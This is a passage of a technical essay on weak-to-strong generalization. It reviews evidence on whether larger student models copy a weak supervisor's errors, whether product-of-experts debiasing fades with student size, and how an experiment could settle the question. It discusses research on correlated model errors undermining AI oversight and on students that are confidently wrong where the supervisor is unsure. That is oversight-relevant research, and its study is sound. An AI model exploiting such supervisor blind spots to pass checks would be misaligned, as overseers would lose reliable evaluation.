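The same paper has evidence that points the other way. Burns and colleagues tracked the student's accuracy against the truth during training. When the gap between student and supervisor was small, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the training data once.

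These students saw each example at most once, so they were learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular examples after seeing them many times.

The two findings are compatible because one compares different students at the end of training and the other follows a single student throughout training. In an invented example, the supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right.

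| Student | Supervisor's mistakes copied (of 30) | New mistakes (of 70) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, halfway | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| Small, at the end | 21 | 6 | 73% |
| Large, halfway | 12 | 4 | 84% |
| Large, at the end | 17 | 3 | 80% |

The large student copies more mistakes and loses accuracy as training goes on, but it finishes with fewer copied mistakes than the small one. If its ceiling is 95%, stopping training halfway would raise its PGR from 0.40 to 0.56.

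The effect in the real experiments is about that size. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the true labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with stopping according to the supervisor's labels. On the chatbot task it added about 5 points. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because it needs the true labels, which a weak supervisor can't provide, and they note that noise may slightly inflate the best scores.

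The trend across sizes therefore describes students trained on a limited number of labels for a few passes. Burns and colleagues didn't stop training early, but a short run on limited data can have much the same effect. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which combines theory with experiments on language models, recommends avoiding excessive training so that the student doesn't overfit to the supervisor's labels. With many more labels, the larger students might have copied more errors, possibly more than the smaller ones. The fall in accuracy at large gaps between supervisor and student is some reason to expect this, but it doesn't show how many labels it would take for the larger students to overtake the smaller ones.

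### Mistakes the student already knows

Burns and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to human supervisors, because a pretrained model has probably learned far more about human mistakes than about a small model's. They suggest testing this, for example by having third-graders label data for the strongest available models.

They also worry that the pretraining data contained many of the answers. Online forums are full of simple science questions like those in SciQ, so the larger students may have done well on the supervisor's mistakes partly because they had seen similar questions. The experiment in which AlexNet supervised two DINO models avoids this problem, since neither student had seen any labels in pretraining. In that experiment, the larger student closed a smaller share of its gap than the smaller one did. This doesn't support the idea that larger students always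 recover more, but the evidence is weak because there were only two students and only a linear layer was trained.

A study of a different training method, *on-policy distillation*, gives some idea of how familiarity with a mistake might matter. In this method, the student writes its own answers and uses the supervisor's probabilities to adjust each word. The common version of the loss (reverse KL) mainly penalizes the student for writing what the supervisor gives low probability, so it does little to teach behaviour that the student never tries.

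*ErrOPD* (2026) tested when a supervisor's error passes to the student under this method. A Qwen3 student that never made the error before training didn't learn it, but every student that already made it in at least 0.11% of its answers reached at least half the supervisor's rate within 42 training steps. The change was sudden, occurring between starting rates of 0.05% and 0.11%. For another pair of models, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

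In another experiment, the student initially ran past the end of lists, while the supervisor sometimes ended them an item too early. Training fixed the student's error but also taught it to stop early, which it had never done before. Training with a supervisor that didn't stop early fixed the student's error just as well, without teaching it to stop early.

These experiments don't compare students of different sizes. Ordinary fine-tuning on labels also works differently, because it can push a student towards answers it would never have produced on its own. Still, a model pretrained on human writing probably makes most common human mistakes at least occasionally. If a rate of one in a thousand is enough for a mistake to spread, a human supervisor's mistakes would often pass to the student, while a small model's unusual mistakes might not.

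### Shortcuts that both models can see

Errors that follow an easy pattern differ from those a small model makes because it lacks knowledge. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) predates the work on weak supervisors, but it measured how a model's reliance on a planted shortcut changes with its capacity. The researchers randomly divided image classes into "positive" and "negative", then inverted the colours of some images, more often the negative ones. In one setting, 70% of inverted images were negative, so a model amplified the bias if it labelled more than 70% of inverted images negative.

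Hall and colleagues trained residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, and varied the number of layers (8 to 110), the width of the layers and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In all three cases, bias amplification was highest in very small or heavily penalized networks, fell to a minimum at a middle capacity, and then rose again. They think that a small network relies on the inversion because it can't extract much else, whereas a large one recognizes both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate networks were not the least biased.

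If the same shape held for supervisor errors, the students in the OpenAI experiments could be on the falling side of the V, and copying would rise again at larger sizes. This is only an analogy, because Hall and colleagues trained networks from scratch on correct labels, whereas a larger pretrained model has more knowledge as well as more capacity. Their results on timing fit more closely. Early in training, networks showed less bias than the data when the object was easier to recognize than the inversion, and amplified the bias heavily when the inversion was easier. A strong student that already knows the task is like the first case, which would explain why it improves before it starts copying.

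Liu, Dong and Lei, in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, put the weak supervisor back into the picture. Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so a classifier can learn to look for grass. Cows elsewhere are the *minority group*, on which the shortcut fails. Call the minority's share of the supervisor's training data a and its share of the student's training data b. Liu, Dong and Lei analyze a regression task in which both models could express the truth and differ only in how efficiently they represent the background. In the simplest case, the student's representation of the background has nothing in common with the supervisor's, and the student has plenty of labels. On a test with equal groups, the two errors are then proportional to

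supervisor: p + D(½ − a)²

student: 1 + D(b − a)²

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of dimensions in which the supervisor represents the background. D is larger when the supervisor's representation separates the two groups more clearly. The table uses p = 2 and D = 20.

| Minority share, supervisor's data (a) | Minority share, student's data (b) | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
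|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The student beats its supervisor whenever the two sets have the same mix, even when that mix is badly skewed. It does worse than the supervisor in the second row, and more labels would not fix that. This is because the supervisor's labels, averaged over a set of examples, are most accurate when the set has the same mix as the supervisor's own training data. A student that doesn't represent the background the way the supervisor does learns from this average, which is less accurate when the mix is different.

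In the last row, a biased supervisor labels balanced data. Balanced data with correct labels is a standard way to remove a shortcut, but here balancing the data raises the student's error from 1.0 to 4.2, because the student trains on many more examples of the kind that the supervisor labels badly.

The experimental results fit this. The researchers took five pretrained image models, paired them in ten ways and trained only a final classification layer on each. They used four sets of images. In one, the background is a clue to the type of bird, and in another it is a clue to whether the animal is a cat or a dog. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, students improved on it most when their own data was about equally skewed, and the gain shrank as their data approached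 balance.

To repair the failures, Liu, Dong and Lei retrain the student on only the examples about which it is most confident, with a loss of (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the supervisor's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. At q = 1 the loss never exceeds 1, so labels to which the student gives a very low probability have little influence. Product-of-experts training does roughly the opposite, since it gives the most influence to labels that are improbable under the bias-only model.

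Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets, and on the bird dataset it was 21% for the worst-served group. When a biased supervisor had labeled balanced data, choosing confident examples mattered more than changing the loss, and the chosen examples included fewer from the minority group. So the method worked partly by discarding examples the supervisor had likely mislabeled. The three comparisons without improvement were all in this setting and used the same image model, MAE.

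None of this evidence ranks students by size. The ten pairs differ in architecture and pretraining method, and the researchers called the more accurate model the stronger one. In their theory, how much of the supervisor's error a student inherits depends on how similarly the two models represent the shortcut, and that similarity may or may not change with size.

### Mistakes that capable models share

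A student can also repeat its supervisor's mistakes without learning them from the labels, if both models would have made them anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

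κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It also uses the probabilities each model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated between more accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base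 architecture.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when the models it tested got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Replacing a single weak supervisor with a panel of them would leave many of the same mistakes.

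These comparisons are between separately developed models, so they don't measure copying. They matter because a student can correct its supervisor only where it knows better. Goel and colleagues trained three strong students (7 to 9 billion parameters) on labels from four weaker supervisors (1 to 3 billion) across 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes before training were less similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models reduced the correlation to −0.35.

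Another measure from the same experiment comes closer than agreement to isolating copied errors. For each pair, Goel and colleagues also trained the strong model on true labels and picked out the test questions that this version got right and the supervisor got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9% of them right. If these tasks have two answers each, as in the original experiments, it gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. That probably overstates the copying, since a second model trained on true labels would also miss some of those questions. But the students were trained with a confidence loss, which reduces copying, so they might have copied more under ordinary training. The student also got 42.2% right on the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model trained on true labels got wrong, so it learned some things from the supervisor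 that the strong model hadn't learned from true labels.

Whether students copy more or fewer errors as models improve may thus depend on whether the student pulls further ahead of its supervisor or both improve together. The OpenAI students copied fewer mistakes as they got further ahead of a fixed supervisor. If developers keep replacing the supervisor with a better model, the two may share more mistakes, and the student's own knowledge would then correct fewer of them.

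### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

The number of mistakes a student makes is a poor guide to how confident it is in them. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is close to undecided. They call the share of the student's errors that fit this description "blind-spot deception", though the measure involves no intent to deceive. In their main setting, a case counts if the student's confidence in the response that people preferred is below 25% and the supervisor's is between 25% and 75%.

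They used Llama models and two datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot responses. They trained the supervisor either by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses or by reinforcement learning against a reward model, then trained the student in the same two ways, using the supervisor's choices as labels. In seven of the eight settings, blind-spot cases made up between 0.2% and 16.2% of the student's errors. In the eighth, which used reinforcement learning for both models, they made up 45.7%. The same combination gave only 7.3% on the other dataset, so the training method alone doesn't determine the share.

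Of the quantities Osooli and colleagues measured, the variance of the student's confidence had the highest rank correlation with this share, at 0.93, or 0.89 without the extreme case. They suggest it as an early warning sign but call the finding exploratory because it rests on eight settings. Part of the correlation is probably built in, because if a student's confidence scores are more spread out, more of them will fall below any fixed threshold, including the scores for its errors.

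These mistakes may or may not come from the supervisor. The student is trained only on which response the supervisor chose, so a choice made at 51% confidence produces the same label as one made at 99%. The student may therefore learn a marginal wrong choice as if it were certain, or it may generalize wrongly from other examples. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations or vary the student's size.

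### The results by type of error

Larger students copy fewer errors of some types, but the evidence on student size is uneven and weakest for the errors that human supervisors make.

| Type of error | Result for larger or more capable students | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in a small model's knowledge | Fewer copied by the end of training, but more overfitting during it when the gap is large | Student sizes, with fixed supervisors |
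| An easily detected shortcut | Amplified most by very small and very large networks | Network sizes, with correct labels and no pretraining |
| A shortcut in a weak supervisor's labels | Inherited less when the two models represent the shortcut differently | Ten pairs of image models |
| Mistakes that capable models share | More overlap between more accurate models | 130 separately developed models |
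| Close calls by the supervisor | Sometimes repeated or replaced with high confidence; effect of size unknown | Training methods |
| Human mistakes familiar from pretraining | More copying expected | Not tested; OpenAI's researchers predict it |

Premise 4 does not hold in general for the first type of error, at least at the training lengths and model sizes that Burns and colleagues used. It could still hold for shortcuts, because a student of any size can detect them and using them helps it match the labels. For mistakes that capable models share, the student ends up wrong, as the premise predicts, but because of its own pretraining. It might have made the same mistakes with perfect labels.

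Human supervisors make errors of several of these types at once. The same reviewer might prefer long answers (a shortcut), believe a popular myth (a shared mistake) and guess on hard questions (close calls). A larger student could copy fewer errors of one type and more of another, and we could not tell which from its overall accuracy.

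## Whether debiasing gains shrink as the student grows

The objection concludes that debiasing weakens as students grow. A direct test would keep the supervisor's labels and the bias-only model fixed, train students of increasing size with and without PoE, and check whether the debiasing gain falls. But the gain could fall because the PoE student gets worse or because the plainly trained student gets better.

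### Three reasons for a smaller gain

The table below uses the same invented supervisor, which makes 30 mistakes in 100 questions. The bias-only model represents 20 of those mistakes and misses 10. Each student answers correctly unless it copies a mistake.

| Student | Copied under plain training (represented + missed) | Copied under PoE training (represented + missed) | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, PoE | Gain |
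|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 + 2 | 0 + 2 | 78% | 98% | 20 |
| Large, learns residual error | 20 + 10 | 12 + 10 | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| Large, offset fades | 20 + 2 | 14 + 2 | 78% | 84% | 6 |
| Large, copies less anyway | 6 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 93% | 99% | 6 |

The student that learns residual error still copies 12 of the represented mistakes because those 12 have a second cause, which the bias-only model can't detect. Removing the first cause is enough to keep the small student from copying them, since it can't detect the second cause either. Likewise, in the length and tone example, the gain fell from 50 points to zero once the student could use tone. If every mistake had a single cause, the gain would stay at 20.

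In the third row, the large student copies mistakes that the bias-only model represents fully, because the bias-only model no longer influences training. In the last row, PoE has little left to remove because plain training already avoids most of the mistakes. The last two rows have the same gain, but their PoE students differ by 15 points in accuracy.

### How a fixed offset fades

The bias-only model is frozen during PoE training, so its logit w acts as a fixed *offset* to the student's logit m. Write the label as y, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The loss on one example is then

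log(1 + exp(−y(m + w)))

Suppose the labels are *hard*, meaning a plain yes or no, and the student is large enough to fit all of them. It can then keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger. Once they are large, the loss is approximately

exp(−y·m) × exp(−y·w)

The offset is now a constant weight on the example, small where the bias-only model favours the label and large where it opposes it. If every bias-only logit lies between −B and B, the weight stays between exp(−B) and exp(B), while the student's factor can get arbitrarily close to zero.

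The table tracks one training example that the supervisor mislabeled. The bias-only model gives the wrong label a probability of 90%, which is a logit of 2.20.

| Loss on the example | PoE student's probability for the wrong label | Plain student's probability for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 99.9% |

At a loss of 0.105, the PoE student has learned nothing from the example, as intended. Once the loss falls to 0.001, it gives the wrong answer almost as much probability as the plain student does.

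This shows only what happens on the training examples. The student's answers to new questions depend on which of the many perfect fits training picks. For a linear student, that choice depends on the *margin*, the smallest value of y·m over the training examples when the student's weight vector has length 1. Compare a classifier with the largest possible margin, γ*, to another that also fits all the labels but has a smaller margin γ. Suppose both have weight vectors of length R, and let n be the number of training examples.

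- The widest-margin classifier has a total loss of at most n·exp(B − Rγ*), because no example has a margin smaller than γ* or a weight larger than exp(B).
- The other classifier has a total loss of at least ½·exp(−B − Rγ), because its worst example alone costs that much.

The widest-margin classifier therefore has the lower loss whenever

R(γ* − γ) > 2B + log(2n)

The bias-only model affects only the fixed right-hand side, while R keeps growing as training continues. In the long run, PoE training and plain training (B = 0) converge to the same widest-margin classifier, so the gain goes to zero. A student too small to fit every label has to trade some examples off against others, so the example weights still affect what it learns.

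The offset can also lose its effect without any memorizing. The ideal student's log-odds are log(q / (1 − q)) − w, where q is how often the supervisor says yes to an input and w is the offset. If the supervisor always gives the same answer to the same input, q is 0 or 1, the first term is infinite and no finite offset can change the sign, even with unlimited labels. A student that learns to predict such a supervisor perfectly on new questions will copy all of its mistakes, including those the bias-only model represents.

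### Soft labels keep the offset in force

A *soft* label is a probability, such as "80% yes". Its loss is lowest at a finite logit, m = log(q / (1 − q)) − w, even for a student that can fit anything, so the logits stop growing and the offset keeps its full size. If the supervisor in the last table had given its wrong answer a probability of 80% instead of a hard label, the PoE student would settle at 31%, however long it trained.

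Soft labels help only if the supervisor is unsure when it is wrong. With a soft label of 99%, the student settles at 92%, the same probability it had reached with a hard label when the loss was 0.01. Replacing every hard label with a probability of 95% also stops the logits from growing, but it removes the difference between confident and hesitant labels. A student that fitted such labels exactly would reject any label that the bias-only model gave more than 95%, including correct ones.

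Soft labels take no extra work when the supervisor is a model, because it already produces probabilities. With human supervisors, trainers would need several reviewers for each question or reviewers who state their confidence. Even then, confident reviewers who share a mistake would produce a label near 100% for the wrong answer.

### Evidence from reweighting and logit adjustment

The derivation makes PoE with hard labels look like example weighting, which researchers have studied more. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed the share of images the network classified as dogs, but the effect was gone after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the models across the 17 weightings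 agreed on a test image, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine networks, which are steadier than single networks.

Two of their checks bear on supervisor errors. They flipped 5% of the training labels so that the true classes no longer separated cleanly, but the network could still fit every label, and the weighting still made little difference. They also added L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights that stops the logits from growing without limit. This restored some of the weighting's effect, as the derivation predicts. Dropout, which regularizes without penalizing large weights, did not.

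*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect of importance weighting fades. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern.

Additive offsets are even closer to PoE. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) studies offsets that trainers add to the logits of rare classes to make a model pay more attention to them. It proves that for linear models that can fit all the labels, these offsets have no effect on the final classifier, and only factors that multiply the logits change it. The theorem covers one offset per class, and PoE has a different offset for each example, but the inequality above only requires the offsets to be bounded.

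They also tested this on bird photographs in which about 95% of the birds appear on a matching background (water or land), training a pretrained image model for 300 passes over the data. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 68.1% with plain training, 70.1% with additive offsets and 75.4% with multiplicative factors. Results varied by more than 2 points between runs, so the additive offsets may have had no effect. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) also favours multiplicative factors for this kind of data.

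Some evidence conflicts with this. Kini and colleagues found that additive offsets raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.8% on an image dataset with very unequal class sizes, slightly more than multiplicative factors did (79.6%). They tuned both methods on the same images they used to report accuracy, which inflates both results, but offsets can still matter at the end of a normal training run.

It therefore matters how long a run must be before the offset fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4. A larger student probably reaches a very low loss in fewer passes, and a student that can predict the supervisor may do so even sooner. But in short fine-tuning runs, a fading offset is unlikely to explain much of any drop in the debiasing gain.

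In principle, an offset that can grow with the student's logits avoids the problem. Clark and colleagues let the student scale the bias-only model's contribution and tested this on question answering with distractor sentences. Without an extra penalty, the average scale was 0.13 and the student scored 42.3, about the same as with plain training (42.5). With the penalty, the average scale was 5.16 and the student scored 51.8, compared with 47.2 for ordinary PoE.

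### Product-of-experts results for different students

In their experiments on how capacity affects PoE, Sanh et al. and Zhao et al. mostly varied the bias-only model and kept the student at one size. Testing the objection requires varying the student's size and keeping the bias-only model fixed.

Clark and colleagues come closest to testing this, since they trained both BERT and a recurrent network without BERT's pretraining against the same bias-only model of word overlap.

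| Student | HANS, plain | HANS, PoE | Gain on HANS | Change on ordinary MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 50.6% | 53.7% | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| BERT | 62.4% | 67.9% | 5.5 | −1.3 |

The more capable student gained more from debiasing and lost less on ordinary data. He et al. also found that debiasing with their overlap features helped BERT more than a simpler word-matching network. These results are only weak evidence against the objection. The recurrent network did little better than guessing on HANS, so it may have lacked the grammatical knowledge to improve, whatever bias the training removed. The two students also differ in architecture and pretraining, and Clark et al. saw large differences between BERT runs.

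*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested three families of pretrained models, each in two sizes, with plain training on MNLI. The table shows the models' accuracy on HANS.

| Family | Base size, plain | Large size, plain | Base size, PoE against overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
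| XLNet | 71.2% | 76.7% | not tested |
| RoBERTa | 72.0% | 80.0% | not tested |

Moving to the larger BERT model helped about as much on HANS as PoE did. It also raised accuracy on ordinary MNLI from 83.5% to 85.7%, whereas PoE lowered it to 82.8%. RoBERTa's base model did better on HANS with plain training than BERT's did with PoE. These results suggest that PoE's gain would shrink in larger models because plain training improves, but Liu and colleagues didn't train a large model with PoE, so this is unconfirmed.

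Other studies agree that larger models rely less on word overlap. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) followed five sizes of BERT and found that reliance on the shortcut mostly fell during training and ended up much lower in the larger models. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reached a similar conclusion but found that better generalization also took longer fine-tuning. In one experiment, RoBERTa-large did well on both HANS and MNLI after training on a subset of hard examples that made up about a quarter of MNLI. Adding another 13%, made up of more biased examples, destroyed its performance on HANS. The paper found no such subset for BERT-base.

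*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) tested a different debiasing method, replacing MNLI with generated data that contains fewer shortcuts. This raised HANS accuracy by up to 13.3 points for the smaller student in the main experiments, but by only 2.9 points for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large probably had much less to gain because it already does well after plain training.

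These findings probably don't carry over to a fallible supervisor. MNLI's labels are mostly correct, so the training data include some pairs with high word overlap that are correctly labeled as not entailed. A larger student can learn from these exceptions, and longer training gives it more chances to. A supervisor who relied on word overlap would mislabel exactly those pairs, so the student would have no exceptions to learn from, however large it was or long it trained. That may be why longer training reduces shortcuts in these studies, while the students in the OpenAI experiments often got worse late in training when the gap to their supervisor was large.

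The most recent study, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026), trained only one student, the 14-million-parameter ELECTRA-small, so it doesn't show whether gains shrink with student size. On SNLI, an older dataset related to MNLI, debiasing changed accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1% and reduced agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%. The method gives each example less weight as the hypothesis-only model's confidence rises, rather than adding logits as the title suggests. Because this is a form of reweighting, its effect would probably fade with long training, and the student made only two passes over the data.

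The paper also gives inconsistent accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. A student that is right 89.1% of the time must agree with a model that is right 57.7% of the time on at least 46.8% of questions, so on the same test set the reported 45.0% agreement is possible only with the lower figure. With that figure, a perfect student would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, so the debiased student's agreement is about what it should be. The paper labels its comparison of weighting strengths "simulated", so that comparison isn't evidence about which strength works best.

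None of these studies trained on a weak supervisor's labels. The closest case is the reward model of Shen and colleagues, which was trained on human preferences but at only one size.

### What a debiased student keeps inside

Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing makes shortcuts easier to detect in BERT's internal states. This suggests that PoE doesn't make a student lose the shortcut, so a larger student wouldn't have to learn it again before the gain could shrink. Their measure, *compression*, is how many times shorter a description of the shortcut labels becomes with the help of those internal states. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to detect.

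The table shows some of the results for word overlap. The last column is accuracy on the HANS examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| BERT model | Compression | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI, no debiasing | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| PoE, small frozen bias-only model | 3.6 | 63.5% |
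| PoE, small bias-only model trained jointly | 4.2 | 73.1% |
| Focal loss, small frozen bias-only model | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Focal loss also gives less weight to the examples that the bias-only model gets right. The researchers compared compression with accuracy on tests like HANS across three datasets and several shortcuts. In six of seven comparisons, models that improved more on the tests also tended to have a more detectable shortcut. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, but each covered only six to eight models, so individual values mean little. The exception was negation in MNLI, where some of the debiased models didn't improve on the test. Debiasing had little effect on how easily a classifier could find other features, such as verb tense or the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, so the rise in detectability was fairly specific to the shortcuts.

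This makes a fading offset more plausible. If a linear classifier can still extract the shortcut from a student, the student may need only a small change to its last layer to use it again. But Mendelson and Belinkov tested only one size of student and didn't continue training to see whether the shortcut returned.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would train students of, say, five sizes from one family of models, pretrained on the same data to minimize differences other than size. At each size, researchers would train one student without PoE and three with it, each of the three using a different bias-only model: a classifier on hand-picked features, a small language model or a medium-sized one. The same three bias-only models would be used at every student size. The labels would come in four versions with roughly equal error rates, on a task for which the researchers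 also have trusted answers.

- *Planted simple errors.* The supervisor nearly always approves answers that contain a certain word. (Flipping the correct label whenever the word appears wouldn't work, because a model that sees only the word couldn't predict the flipped label.) Clark and colleagues planted a similar cue in MNLI by adding a token that usually matched the correct label. PoE raised accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.9% when the token was uninformative.
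- *Planted complex errors.* The supervisor approves wrong answers that make one particular mistake in reasoning, such as treating a correlation as a cause. The researchers would check on held-out examples that none of the bias-only models can predict these errors.
- *Combined errors.* Both cues push the supervisor towards approval, but only together do they outweigh the truth.
- *Natural errors.* The labels come from a much smaller model or from people without expertise in the task.

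Running every combination with hard and with soft labels gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 160 settings. Each size also needs a student trained on the trusted answers. The researchers would test every student early in training, again after one pass through the data, and again at a very low training loss.

The main measures are the debiasing gain and how often the student agrees with the supervisor's errors. Each error counts as represented if the bias-only model also favours the wrong answer, and as missed otherwise, and agreement is measured separately for the two groups. To avoid counting mistakes the student would have made anyway as copied, the researchers would subtract the mistakes that a student of the same size makes on the same questions after training on trusted answers.

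| If the gain shrinks because... | Accuracy of the PoE student | Accuracy of the plain student | Effect of soft labels | Effect of a stronger bias-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the student learns residual error | Falls with size | Falls or stays level | Little | Restores gain, until it removes the task |
| the offset fades | Falls with size and training length | Roughly level | Restores gain | Little, with long enough training |
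| plain training copies less | Level or rising | Rises | Little | Little |

The error types separate these explanations further. The bias-only model captures nearly all planted simple errors, so a fall in the PoE student's accuracy with these errors suggests that the offset is fading. With planted complex errors, debiasing should give almost no gain at any student size. If larger students copy more of these errors under both kinds of training, premises 3 and 4 of the objection are right for them, even though the gain hasn't shrunk. The combined errors are the strongest case for the objection, because the gain should fall once the student is large enough to detect the complex cue. With natural errors from a small model, plain training will most likely improve with student size, since larger students in the OpenAI experiments copied fewer such mistakes.

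If the objection is wrong, the PoE student's accuracy on the combined and natural errors should hold steady or rise as the student grows, regardless of how the debiasing gain changes.

Random variation between runs could hide whether the gains shrink. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on the misleading half of HANS had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. A change in gain between two student sizes depends on four average accuracies, so with six runs behind each average, its standard error would be about 5 points. A drop in the gain from 20 points to 12 could then be due to chance. Planted errors may give steadier results than HANS because the test questions can come from the same source as the training questions, so it would make sense to run the planted-error settings first.

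Human labels matter most for the objection but are the hardest to use, because researchers need trusted answers to the questions that labelers get wrong. Researchers could have non-experts label questions that experts have already settled. This would cover mistakes that experts can recognize, but not mistakes that experts also make.

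## Ways to reach the errors that the bias-only model misses

A larger bias-only model captures more of a supervisor's errors, but past some size, correcting for it also removes the task signal. Other methods try to capture the errors that a bias-only model misses by changing how the student uses the model, adding more bias-only models, or using none.

### Letting the student scale the subtraction

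PoE training subtracts the bias-only model's log-odds in full on every input. Clark and colleagues call their alternative, in which the student scales the subtraction, the *Learned-Mixin*:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The student computes g(x) from its last hidden layer, using a function that keeps the scale positive. The student can therefore reduce the bias-only model's influence but can't reverse it. When g(x) = 1, the method is ordinary PoE. In Clark and colleagues' test with a planted cue in MNLI, the scale averaged 1.91 where the cue was informative and 0.00 where it was random.

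The training loss doesn't determine the scale, so Clark and colleagues add a penalty to stop the student from setting it to zero and learning the bias itself:

R = λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))

H is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is small only when the scaled bias-only prediction clearly favours some answer, so it pushes the scale up. This version is called Learned-Mixin+H. The table shows accuracy on tests where the shortcut no longer works. In the last row, the training data contain no questions whose answer is a place, and every test question has a place as its answer.

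| Test | Plain training | PoE | Learned-Mixin | Learned-Mixin+H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue with a reliability marker | 63.2% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| VQA-CP (questions about pictures) | 39.2% | 39.9% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| HANS, with BERT | 62.4% | 67.9% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| TriviaQA-CP (places) | 41.2% | 44.4% | 41.2% | 47.8% |

The scaled version with the penalty does best on three of the four tests, but ordinary PoE does better on HANS. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary questions in SQuAD, the question-answering dataset, from 80.6 with plain training to 78.6 with PoE and 75.9 with the penalty. Clark and colleagues chose λ using the test sets, and its best value ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across the experiments.

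The penalty also has no natural stopping point. It keeps falling as the scale grows, and an ideal student can always compensate, so in theory the scale grows without limit and the student ends up rejecting whatever the bias-only model favours. The example with length and tone shows how narrow the useful range can be. If the bias-only model sees only length, a student that can use tone learns

1.2T + (1.5 − 1.02g)A + 1.0B

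With g = 1, the student's accuracy is 75%. Between about 1.27 and 1.67 it is 100%, because the length term nearly vanishes. Above that range it drops back to 75%, and beyond about 3.6 it is 50%, because the student prefers short answers so strongly that it ignores whether they are true. The tone term stays at 1.0 for every g, because scaling can correct a pattern that the bias-only model underrates but not one that it omits.

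A more capable student should be better at both absorbing the bias and overcorrecting for it. Clark and colleagues varied the student's size within a task only on HANS, where they compared BERT with a recurrent network. The version with the penalty gained 3.8 points with BERT and 2.8 points with the recurrent network.

### Several bias-only models

Another way is to add a second bias-only model for the error that the first one misses. In the same example, a model that sees only tone learns 0.60B from the supervisor's labels. If PoE training subtracts this term along with the 1.02A from the length model, the student is left with 1.2T + 0.48A + 0.40B and gets every answer right. This requires someone to think of tone first, just as Zhao and colleagues needed a list of shortcuts when they combined bias-only models for MNLI.

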